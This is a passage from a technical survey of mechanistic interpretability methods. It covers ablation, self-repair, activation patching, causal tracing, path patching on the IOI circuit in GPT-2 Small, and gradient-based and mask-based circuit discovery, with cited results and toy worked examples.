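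Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in this experiment, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The experiment covers only one task with a one-word answer, so its explanation may not apply to all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes two kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

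Cancellation between components is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse the previous layer's contribution in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, yet it has backup heads, so this pattern can't explain every case of self-repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads can mask the effect of removing a circuit's main heads. Removing the three main Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference on the indirect object identification (IOI) task only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact network,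 activations, gradients and individual ablation effects can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

Their solution is to remove a known set of heads first, then rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. In the toy network, removing b alone has no effect, but removing it after a changes y from 1 to 0. On IOI, this method identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. It needs the right starting set, since the score fell to about 0.40 when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

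Self-repair is a smaller problem for a researcher who only wants to know which components matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when self-repair shrinks their measured effects. Components of borderline importance are easier to misclassify.

### Size-matched controls

A large ablation effect can also be misleading, because any replacement shifts the residual stream and some points in a network are sensitive to almost any shift. The size of the shift also varies between components. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares rarely active features from a sparse autoencoder with features from a random control. The autoencoder's features had smaller raw effects than the control's, but larger effects relative to the size of the shift.

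In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this problem on image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ is the same as adding the vector x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, they left the block's output in place and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same point, but is no longer aligned with what the block computed.

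They ran the smallest model, MambaVision-T, on 50,000 images. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Blocks changed | Ablation | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| the most damaging single block | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| the final attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| all six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| all six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

For the block in the first row, the control lowered accuracy at least as much as the ablation did, even though it did not remove the block's output. In an ordinary ablation study, which lacks this control, the block would rank as the most important. Averaged over all 12 single blocks, the ablations and controls differed by 0.016 points. The control shows how much of an ablation's effect any change of the same size at the same place would typically cause. For single blocks of MambaVision-T, such a change accounts for nearly all of the lost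 accuracy.

The attention blocks seem to share useful work that single ablations can't detect. When Kousar and Zia removed all six blocks together, the control explained only 7.81 of the 20.58 points, even though they used matching shuffles so that the changes from different blocks still added up.

Other networks also gave different results. Kousar and Zia measured the differences between ablation and control relative to the ablation damage, where 0 means the controls reproduced all the damage. MambaVision-T scored 0.20, while the attention-only classifiers Swin-T and DeiT-Small scored 0.24 and 0.91. Researchers therefore can't assume a standard correction and have to run the control on each network they study.

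### Ablation as a baseline

If ablating a component changes the output, then on the inputs tested, the output depends on whether the component has its original value or the replacement. Ablation measures this effect directly, without a linear approximation. If the ablation also does clearly more damage than a control perturbation of the same size, that is evidence that the content of the activation mattered. If the output doesn't change, the ablation shows much less, because the component may be irrelevant or another component may have taken over its role.

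More elaborate methods still need to be compared with ablation, partly because ablation sometimes works better, as it did in Lee and colleagues' test with a planted trigger word. Ablation can also provide evidence against a proposed circuit. If removing the circuit does no more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size, its supporters need to show that another part of the network compensated for the loss.

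Ablation doesn't identify what information a component carried. Removing one of the S-Inhibition Heads from the IOI circuit may make "Mary" less likely, but a researcher can't tell from the drop whether the head signalled which name was repeated or where the repeated name appeared. To separate these possibilities, the researcher needs a replacement that changes only the information about the name or only the information about its position.

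## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of a model with the same component's activation from a run on a different prompt. If the prompts contain a repeated name, for example, they can differ only in that name or only in its position. Researchers interpret the resulting change in output as an indirect effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis.

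### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In an example from Pearl, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug's direct effect bypasses the aspirin, its indirect effect works through the aspirin, and its total effect includes both.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used this framework to study gender bias, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators, like the aspirin in the example. For the prompt "The nurse said that", it measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In the paper's worked example, this ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1.

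Let Y(p, q) be the output on prompt p when the mediator has the value it takes on prompt q. For the change from "nurse" to "man",

total effect = Y(man, man) − Y(nurse, nurse)

direct effect = Y(man, nurse) − Y(nurse, nurse)

indirect effect = Y(nurse, man) − Y(nurse, nurse)

Vig and colleagues divide each of these by Y(nurse, nurse), which gives a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. In the toy network y = min(1, a + b), let the input change from x = 0 to x = 1 and treat a as the mediator. The total effect is 1. The indirect effect is also 1 because setting a to 1 is enough to produce y = 1, and the direct effect is 1 because b produces y = 1 even if a stays at 0. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to 2, twice the total effect.

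Individual effects can also understate a joint effect. When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons of GPT-2 Small one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match that joint effect. For attention heads, by contrast, the individual effects summed to within about 11% of the joint effect in every size of GPT-2, on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 Small, changing ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

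### The patching procedure

Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and the counterfactual in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". A basic patching experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite that component with the saved activation. Let everything after it recompute.
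3. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.
4. Repeat for every other component.

This is resample ablation with a matched prompt instead of a random one. Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, saving activations from the clean run and inserting them one at a time into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version that damages the clean run "noising" and the one that repairs the counterfactual run "denoising", though neither requires random noise.

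Researchers usually rescale the result. For denoising, the score is

(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

where each term is a logit difference. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the counterfactual and 0 after patching, the component has restored half of the gap and scores 0.5. Every component needs its own run, which becomes expensive in large models, so researchers often estimate the scores from gradients instead.

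### Noising and denoising disagree

In the toy network, noising a alone amounts to zero ablation at x = 1, so the effect is 0. Denoising a alone sets a = 1 in the counterfactual run, which raises y from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The results for the AND network and the average are different:

| Patching a alone | OR: min(1, a + b) | AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | Average: (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: fall in y | 0 | 1 | ½ |
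| Denoising: rise in y | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Noising misses a redundant component because its partner still works. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. Denoising misses a component that needs a partner, because the partner still has its counterfactual value. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it.

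In the mediation formulas, denoising measures the indirect effect of moving from the counterfactual to the clean prompt, and noising measures the total effect minus the direct effect. The two scores are therefore equal exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that this was approximately true for the attention heads they studied, so the choice between denoising and noising probably matters little for those heads.

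A high denoising score for a late component may partly reflect earlier computation, because the component's saved activation already includes the results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt is a pair of random words, restoring the neuron alone recovers "Prize", since its saved activation already reflects both words, but restoring the head alone does not. Noising identifies both components because corrupting either one disrupts the prediction.

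### What the second prompt holds fixed

As with the IOI counterfactuals, the choice of second prompt determines what patching can find. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the language, so the experiment can locate where the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian translation of the original prompt instead would let the experiment locate where the model handles the language.

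Patching reveals less when the two inputs are very different. Cirillo and colleagues patched a sound classifier between a recording of a vacuum cleaner and a recording of rain. Inserting the vacuum cleaner's activation from the first MLP block into the rain run raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Patching the second or third block could do the same. This shows that early blocks carry information the model uses to tell the two sounds apart, but not which information, because the recordings differ in so many ways.

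Wang and colleagues used much narrower contrasts to find out whether the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit signal which name is repeated (John) or where it first appeared. The researchers built prompts that changed one signal and preserved the other, for example by swapping the positions of the first two names. They then patched the heads' outputs from these prompts into the original run and measured the logit difference, which was 3.55 without patching:

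| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the results, but the position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. The formula 2.31p + 0.99n approximates all six results, where p is 1 for an original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name signal. Its mean error is 7% of the original logit difference.

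### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used patching to look for stored facts. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising with three runs. In the first, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the words "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The third repeats the second but restores one hidden state from the first run, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

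"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the hidden state at the last word of the subject had its largest average effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 percentage points. This early effect was a new finding, while the late effect just before the answer was unsurprising.

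Restoring single MLP or attention layers had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last word of the subject, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6. When they restored an early hidden state but kept the later MLP blocks at that position in their noisy condition, most of the recovery disappeared. Freezing attention in the same way did not have this effect. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

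Meng and colleagues also compared their traces with integrated gradients, which they found sensitive to local features but less informative about the overall route information takes through the model. Nobody knows the true route in GPT-2 XL, so the comparison can't establish which method is more accurate.

### Path patching and the IOI circuit

Suppose that patching head A changes the output. Head A may write to the output directly, or it may only affect head B, which then writes to the output. Ordinary patching gives A the same kind of score either way. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the IOI study, isolates one connection from a sender to a receiver:

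1. Save the activations of every head on the original prompt and on a new one.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its new value and every other head frozen at its original value. MLP blocks recompute. Record what the receiver gets as input.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the receiver that recorded input and letting everything after it recompute. Measure the change in logit difference.

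Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them. For the new prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

The researchers worked backward from the output. Patching the direct paths to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) strongly increased the model's preference for the right name. These heads, which the researchers called Name Mover Heads, placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on that name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced the model's preference for the right name, perhaps keeping it from being overconfident.

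Next, the researchers patched the paths into the Name Mover Heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. Patching all four made the Name Mover Heads attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called the four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and the researchers used path patching to find four earlier heads that affect what they read there. Two are Duplicate Token Heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two are Induction Heads, a type known for continuing repeated sequences, which attend to the word after the first "John". The Induction Heads depend on Previous Token Heads, which record at each word what came before it.

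To test the complete circuit of 26 heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over the sentences with three names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is a faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is replaced. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit, came even closer to the full model's logit difference, so faithfulness alone was not a reason to prefer the complete circuit.

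Their harder test, for completeness, was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether both still performed alike. The gap in performance was small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that made the gap largest, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model contains relevant parts that the circuit lacks.

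The circuit suggested a way to confuse GPT-2 Small. If the model rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary as well should cause mistakes. When an added sentence mentioned Mary a second time, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result is useful evidence because it concerns behaviour outside the original test sentences.

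Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that patching studies should state the assumptions that connect patching results to a claim about mechanism. These assumptions include that the chosen components cover every causal route, and that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route, which can happen when researchers patch only some directions in a hidden vector. Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section dedicated to such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts. A smaller check of the main text of ten papers also found no such section. Wang and colleagues did test one of these assumptions, completeness, and reported where it failed.

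### Corruptions and metrics

Patching results also depend on what can look like technical details, such as how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced facts in GPT-2 XL again, using two ways of corrupting the subject. One added random noise, as Meng and colleagues did. The other replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Across different window sizes, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it was barely noticeable.

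Zhang and Nanda found signs in the IOI circuit that noise disrupts a model's normal operation. The Name Mover Heads usually put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but when the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring all four S-Inhibition Heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after replacing the name. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although that head helps with the task on normal prompts. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement produced a sharper peak than noise did.

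The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" caused most variants to miss at least two of the three Name Mover Heads, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three in almost every variant. Different results make sense because the two changes affect different information, but a researcher who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that the heads at the end of the circuit were unimportant.

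Measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide components that work against the right answer. In one IOI experiment, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03. An opposing component could lower this by at most 0.03, and the test missed one of the two opposing heads. Probability also exaggerates changes near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

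Both papers favour the logit difference, but this metric can make damage to the model look like partial recovery. In a counterfactual run, the wrong answer usually has a much higher logit than the right one. A patch that damages the model can shrink that gap, which raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately and comparing several metrics.

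Patching several layers together can also produce sharp peaks. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers with the sum of the layers' separate effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original tracing study, the joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. A joint effect is real, but it is an effect of the whole group and is only weak evidence about the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

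### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their account of factual recall with an editing method, ROME. It changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME worked well in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. If it does, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) completes correctly, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could overwrite the fact there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers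 it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among successful edits for tracing to explain. This can't be the whole reason, because tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these broader tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%, although much more variation remained. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject.

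These results show that the layer with the strongest tracing effect isn't necessarily the best place to edit a fact, and that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. They don't show that tracing is wrong about where information travels during an ordinary run. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, and they still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last word of the subject.

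Adding a third component c to the toy network gives y = min(1, a + b + c), where c = 0 for every input. Patching c between x = 0 and x = 1 has no effect, because its value is the same in both runs. But changing its weights so that c is always 1 makes y = 1 for every input, even though c carried no information about x before the edit. Something similar may happen in GPT-J, where Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They studied simple English facts in two models, and caution that larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

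### Interactions that single patches miss

A circuit diagram combines measurements that researchers made one at a time. If patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, the diagram suggests that B would still contribute about 0.5 after a change to an earlier head, A. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches generally can't confirm this.

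Summarise the two heads' outputs as numbers a and b. Suppose that b = a in an ordinary run and that both are 0 on the clean prompt. Two possible mechanisms are

y = b

y = b + a(b − a)

Patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 1, and both formulas give y = 1. Patching B to 1 leaves a at 0, and both formulas give y = 1. The extra term is zero in every state that a single patch can produce. To see a difference, a researcher has to set a = 1 and hold b at 0, which gives 0 under the first formula and −1 under the second.

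Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-patch experiments can miss when each head's output is an affine function (linear plus a constant) of earlier heads' outputs. They consider all polynomials up to the third degree. With two heads, such a polynomial has ten terms, so there are ten dimensions to determine. Single patches test it only along two lines that cross at the clean state. Four numbers determine a cubic along each line, and the lines share one point, so the data fix seven numbers and leave three of the ten dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five heads, the data fix 16 of 56 dimensions and leave 71.4% undetermined.

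These percentages describe a space of possible formulas, not the probability that a real mechanism contains a hidden term. They also depend on the type of connection. Only terms of the fifth degree or higher can stay hidden when the connection is an idealised normalisation step, and no polynomial term can when it is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

In real models, single patches gave some evidence about these interactions, but it was weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each pair, they used the connection between the layers to predict which interaction would be hard to see. In 171 runs, this interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both layers together. This doesn't show that the models use such interactions. Kadu and colleagues also note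 that they designed this analysis after inspecting the data, that the runs share prompts and tasks, and that reducing each layer's output to one number may discard relevant information.

To measure an interaction directly, they ran the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for the clean output. The measure is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

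T is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the original toy network, replacing a and b with their counterfactual values gives T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, an interaction as large as the total effect.

The interaction was far smaller in the IOI circuit. Kadu and colleagues used S-Inhibition Heads as A and Name Mover Heads as B. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover Head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. This figure averages over many replacement values, and the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A cubic formula fitted to the single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction.

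Kadu and colleagues then fixed their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The interaction was small enough to meet both size criteria in all eight templates. They still call the result exploratory, because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit failed. Most of the interactions for those heads were too small to distinguish from numerical error.

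The test also leaves out the most important link between these heads. According to Wang and colleagues, S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Mover Heads attend, and therefore what they write. The test blocks this effect by forcing the Name Mover Head's output to a chosen value, so it shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively afterward.

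## Can gradients stand in for interventions when searching for circuits?

Exact activation patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every component and every pair of prompts. This is manageable for GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, but a circuit also includes edges, the connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in this model. There are so many because every node feeds all later layers and each head has three separate inputs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what information it copies from them.

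Finer components require many more patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each MLP neuron at each token position as a component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Running that many patches is impractical, so researchers either automate the search over a coarser graph or estimate the effects without patching.

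### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and removes edges until removing more would do too much damage. To remove an edge, ACDC gives the receiving node the sender's output from the counterfactual run and leaves the sender's other edges unchanged.

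1. Choose a threshold τ, run the model on the counterfactual input and save its activations.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, try removing one incoming edge. Keep all earlier removals in place and rerun the model on the clean input.
4. If the output moves further from the full model's output by less than τ, leave the edge out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. When no nodes are left, the surviving edges are the circuit.

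Conmy and colleagues usually measure the distance in step 4 by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If G is the full model and H the current subgraph, ACDC drops edge e when

KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

ACDC keeps earlier removals in place, which changes how the search handles redundancy. In the toy network y = min(1, a + b), noising one component at a time misses both. If ACDC tries a first, y stays at 1, so it removes a's edge. Removing b's edge then lowers y to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge, and the circuit consists of b. Trying b first would instead give a circuit consisting of a. Either circuit gives the right output for both inputs, but neither is the whole mechanism. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which edge order also affected their results on a real model.

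On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68. ACDC was worse at finding components that oppose the right answer. On indirect object identification (IOI), with the logit difference as its metric, it missed the heads that lower the right name's logit, since removing such a head raises the logit difference and so doesn't count as damage. With KL divergence, it found these heads only at very small thresholds.

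ACDC also still requires a lot of compute, because it needs a forward pass for each edge it tries and a researcher usually has to repeat the search at several thresholds.

### One backward pass for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patches together. Let M be the output score, such as the logit difference, and consider it as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the input fixed. If the counterfactual activation a′ is close to a, a straight line approximates the change in M:

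M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

For a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes cover the whole model. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

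The formula above uses the gradient from the clean run, so it estimates the effect of noising. Nanda's original version estimates the effect of denoising, using the gradient from the counterfactual run.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from sender u to receiver v, where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's clean and counterfactual outputs, the score is

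(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input to v)

This works because a node's input is the sum of earlier nodes' outputs. Patching the edge from u to v changes v's input by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ, so one difference per sender and one gradient per receiver are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Hanna and colleagues point out that this formula is essentially the same as an older input attribution method, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between an input and a baseline. Attribution patching uses the counterfactual activation as the baseline. It computes the score without intervening on a component, and mathematically it is an attribution method.

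The score, however, estimates a causal effect, that of a particular patch, and a researcher can run the patch to measure the error. Most uses of a saliency map have no comparable check, since it is unclear which experiment the map is supposed to predict. The categories "causal" and "attribution" therefore overlap. A gradient score can be good or bad evidence about an intervention, depending on the size of its error.

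That error is sometimes large. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as they should have been. In Nanda's tests on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the approximation was good for head outputs but bad for the first MLP block and the full residual stream. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the full residual stream changes the entire input to later layers.

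EAP fails completely with some metrics, such as KL divergence from the clean model. This divergence is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. EAP then gives every edge a score of 0, however important the edge is.

### A flat gradient, worked by hand

The same failure can affect a single component. Merge the toy network's two copies of x into one component that counts twice, so that

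y = min(1, 2a)

The clean input gives a = 1 and y = 1, and the counterfactual gives a = 0 and y = 0. Patching a from 1 to 0 therefore changes y by −1. But at a = 1 the output is at its cap, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching predicts no change.

Since a′ − a = −1, each estimate below is the gradient multiplied by −1:

| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient | Estimated change in y |
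|---|---|---|
| clean point, a = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| counterfactual point, a = 0 | 2 | −2 |
| average of those two points | 1 | −1 |
| average over a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| average over the whole path from 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 |

Averaging the gradient over the whole path always gives the exact effect, for the same reason that integrated gradients are complete. The two-point average happens to be exact here. For y = min(1, 4a), the endpoint gradients are 4 and 0, so the two-point estimate would be −2, although the true change is still −1.

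For a single component, averaging gradients over a path is slower than exact patching, because it takes several forward and backward passes while an exact patch takes one forward pass. Averaging saves time only if many components can share those passes. EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, has two forms that share them differently.

Hanna and colleagues' version works on inputs. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network) in m different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

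(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂(input to v), computed on the blend x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the clean and counterfactual embeddings. All edges share the same m blends, and five are usually enough.

The other form interpolates activations, moving a sender's output from its clean to its counterfactual value in steps and averaging the receiver's gradient over those steps. Changing an early layer alters the later ones, so the researcher has to handle each layer separately. Mueller and colleagues note that the number of passes therefore grows with the number of steps times the number of layers, while the input version needs a number of passes that grows only with the number of steps.

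These versions can disagree about redundant components. In the earlier example, y = min(1, a + b), suppose that a and b are in different layers. The activation version lowers a from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1. The sum never drops below the cap, so a scores 0, which is the correct effect of noising a alone. The input version lowers x, which lowers a and b together, so each scores −½, the same equal split that integrated gradients gave. These scores are wrong as estimates of a single patch, but they do show that both components are involved.

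### Better circuits from imperfect estimates

This difference may help explain an odd result. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with the input version of EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, and computed the exact effect of patching each edge. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than EAP's on every task. But its total error wasn't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking. Even so, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

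Hanna and colleagues attribute this to how the methods score the most important edges. Among roughly the top 50, EAP-IG agreed with exact patching better than EAP did. Errors lower in the ranking matter little because those edges never enter a small circuit, but omitting a single top edge can make the circuit fail. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges.

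Exact single-edge effects were not always the best guide either. On a task where the model must name a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", a version of EAP-IG that used KL divergence found more faithful circuits than exact patching did. A circuit's performance depends on the combined effect of changing tens of thousands of edges, which patching one edge at a time does not measure. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuits may have scored well partly because they left out heads that work against the right answer.

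The intermediate blends also matter less than the theory suggests. Averaging the clean and counterfactual gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

A variant called EAP-GP changes the path instead. It starts at the clean embeddings and takes steps that bring the model's output closer to its counterfactual output (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). This can avoid regions where a straight path has nearly flat gradients, but it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

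### Learning a mask

Mask learning uses gradients to choose a whole circuit at once, without scoring each part separately. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, to search for circuits. Each component gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the model runs with

m · (clean activation) + (1 − m) · (counterfactual activation)

in place of the component's usual activation. Gradient descent adjusts the masks and leaves the model's weights alone. The training loss adds the KL divergence from the full model to a penalty for keeping components, and a coefficient sets the balance between them. At the end, the researcher rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

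Edge pruning does the same for edges. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling also learns a mask over edges. During training it varies how fully it ablates each edge and uses the gradients at these partial ablations to update the mask. Mueller and colleagues could run it only on their smaller models, because its memory use grows too quickly.

Masks take interactions into account, since the loss depends on all the components together. In the toy OR network, the masked output on the clean input is min(1, mₐ + m_b). With a small penalty on mₐ + m_b, training brings the total to about 1, which shows that the network doesn't need both components in full. But every split of that total gives the same loss. Masks of 0.9 and 0.1 round to a circuit containing only a, while masks of 0.1 and 0.9 round to one containing only b. Masks of 0.6 and 0.4 also round to a circuit containing only a, even though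 the two values are close.

Optimisation can also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues tested their methods on networks whose original behaviour they had destroyed by scrambling the trained weights. Subnetwork probing could still lower its loss on these networks, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. All the methods did much better on the trained network, so they detect something real, but a low loss is weaker evidence of a circuit when an optimiser has minimised that loss directly.

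IBCircuit, another mask method, doesn't need counterfactual prompts. According to Seth and colleagues, it trains its mask on clean inputs alone and uses an information penalty to keep the circuit small. This helps when the data has no matched prompt pairs, but the resulting circuit doesn't isolate one controlled difference between two prompts.

### Information flow routes

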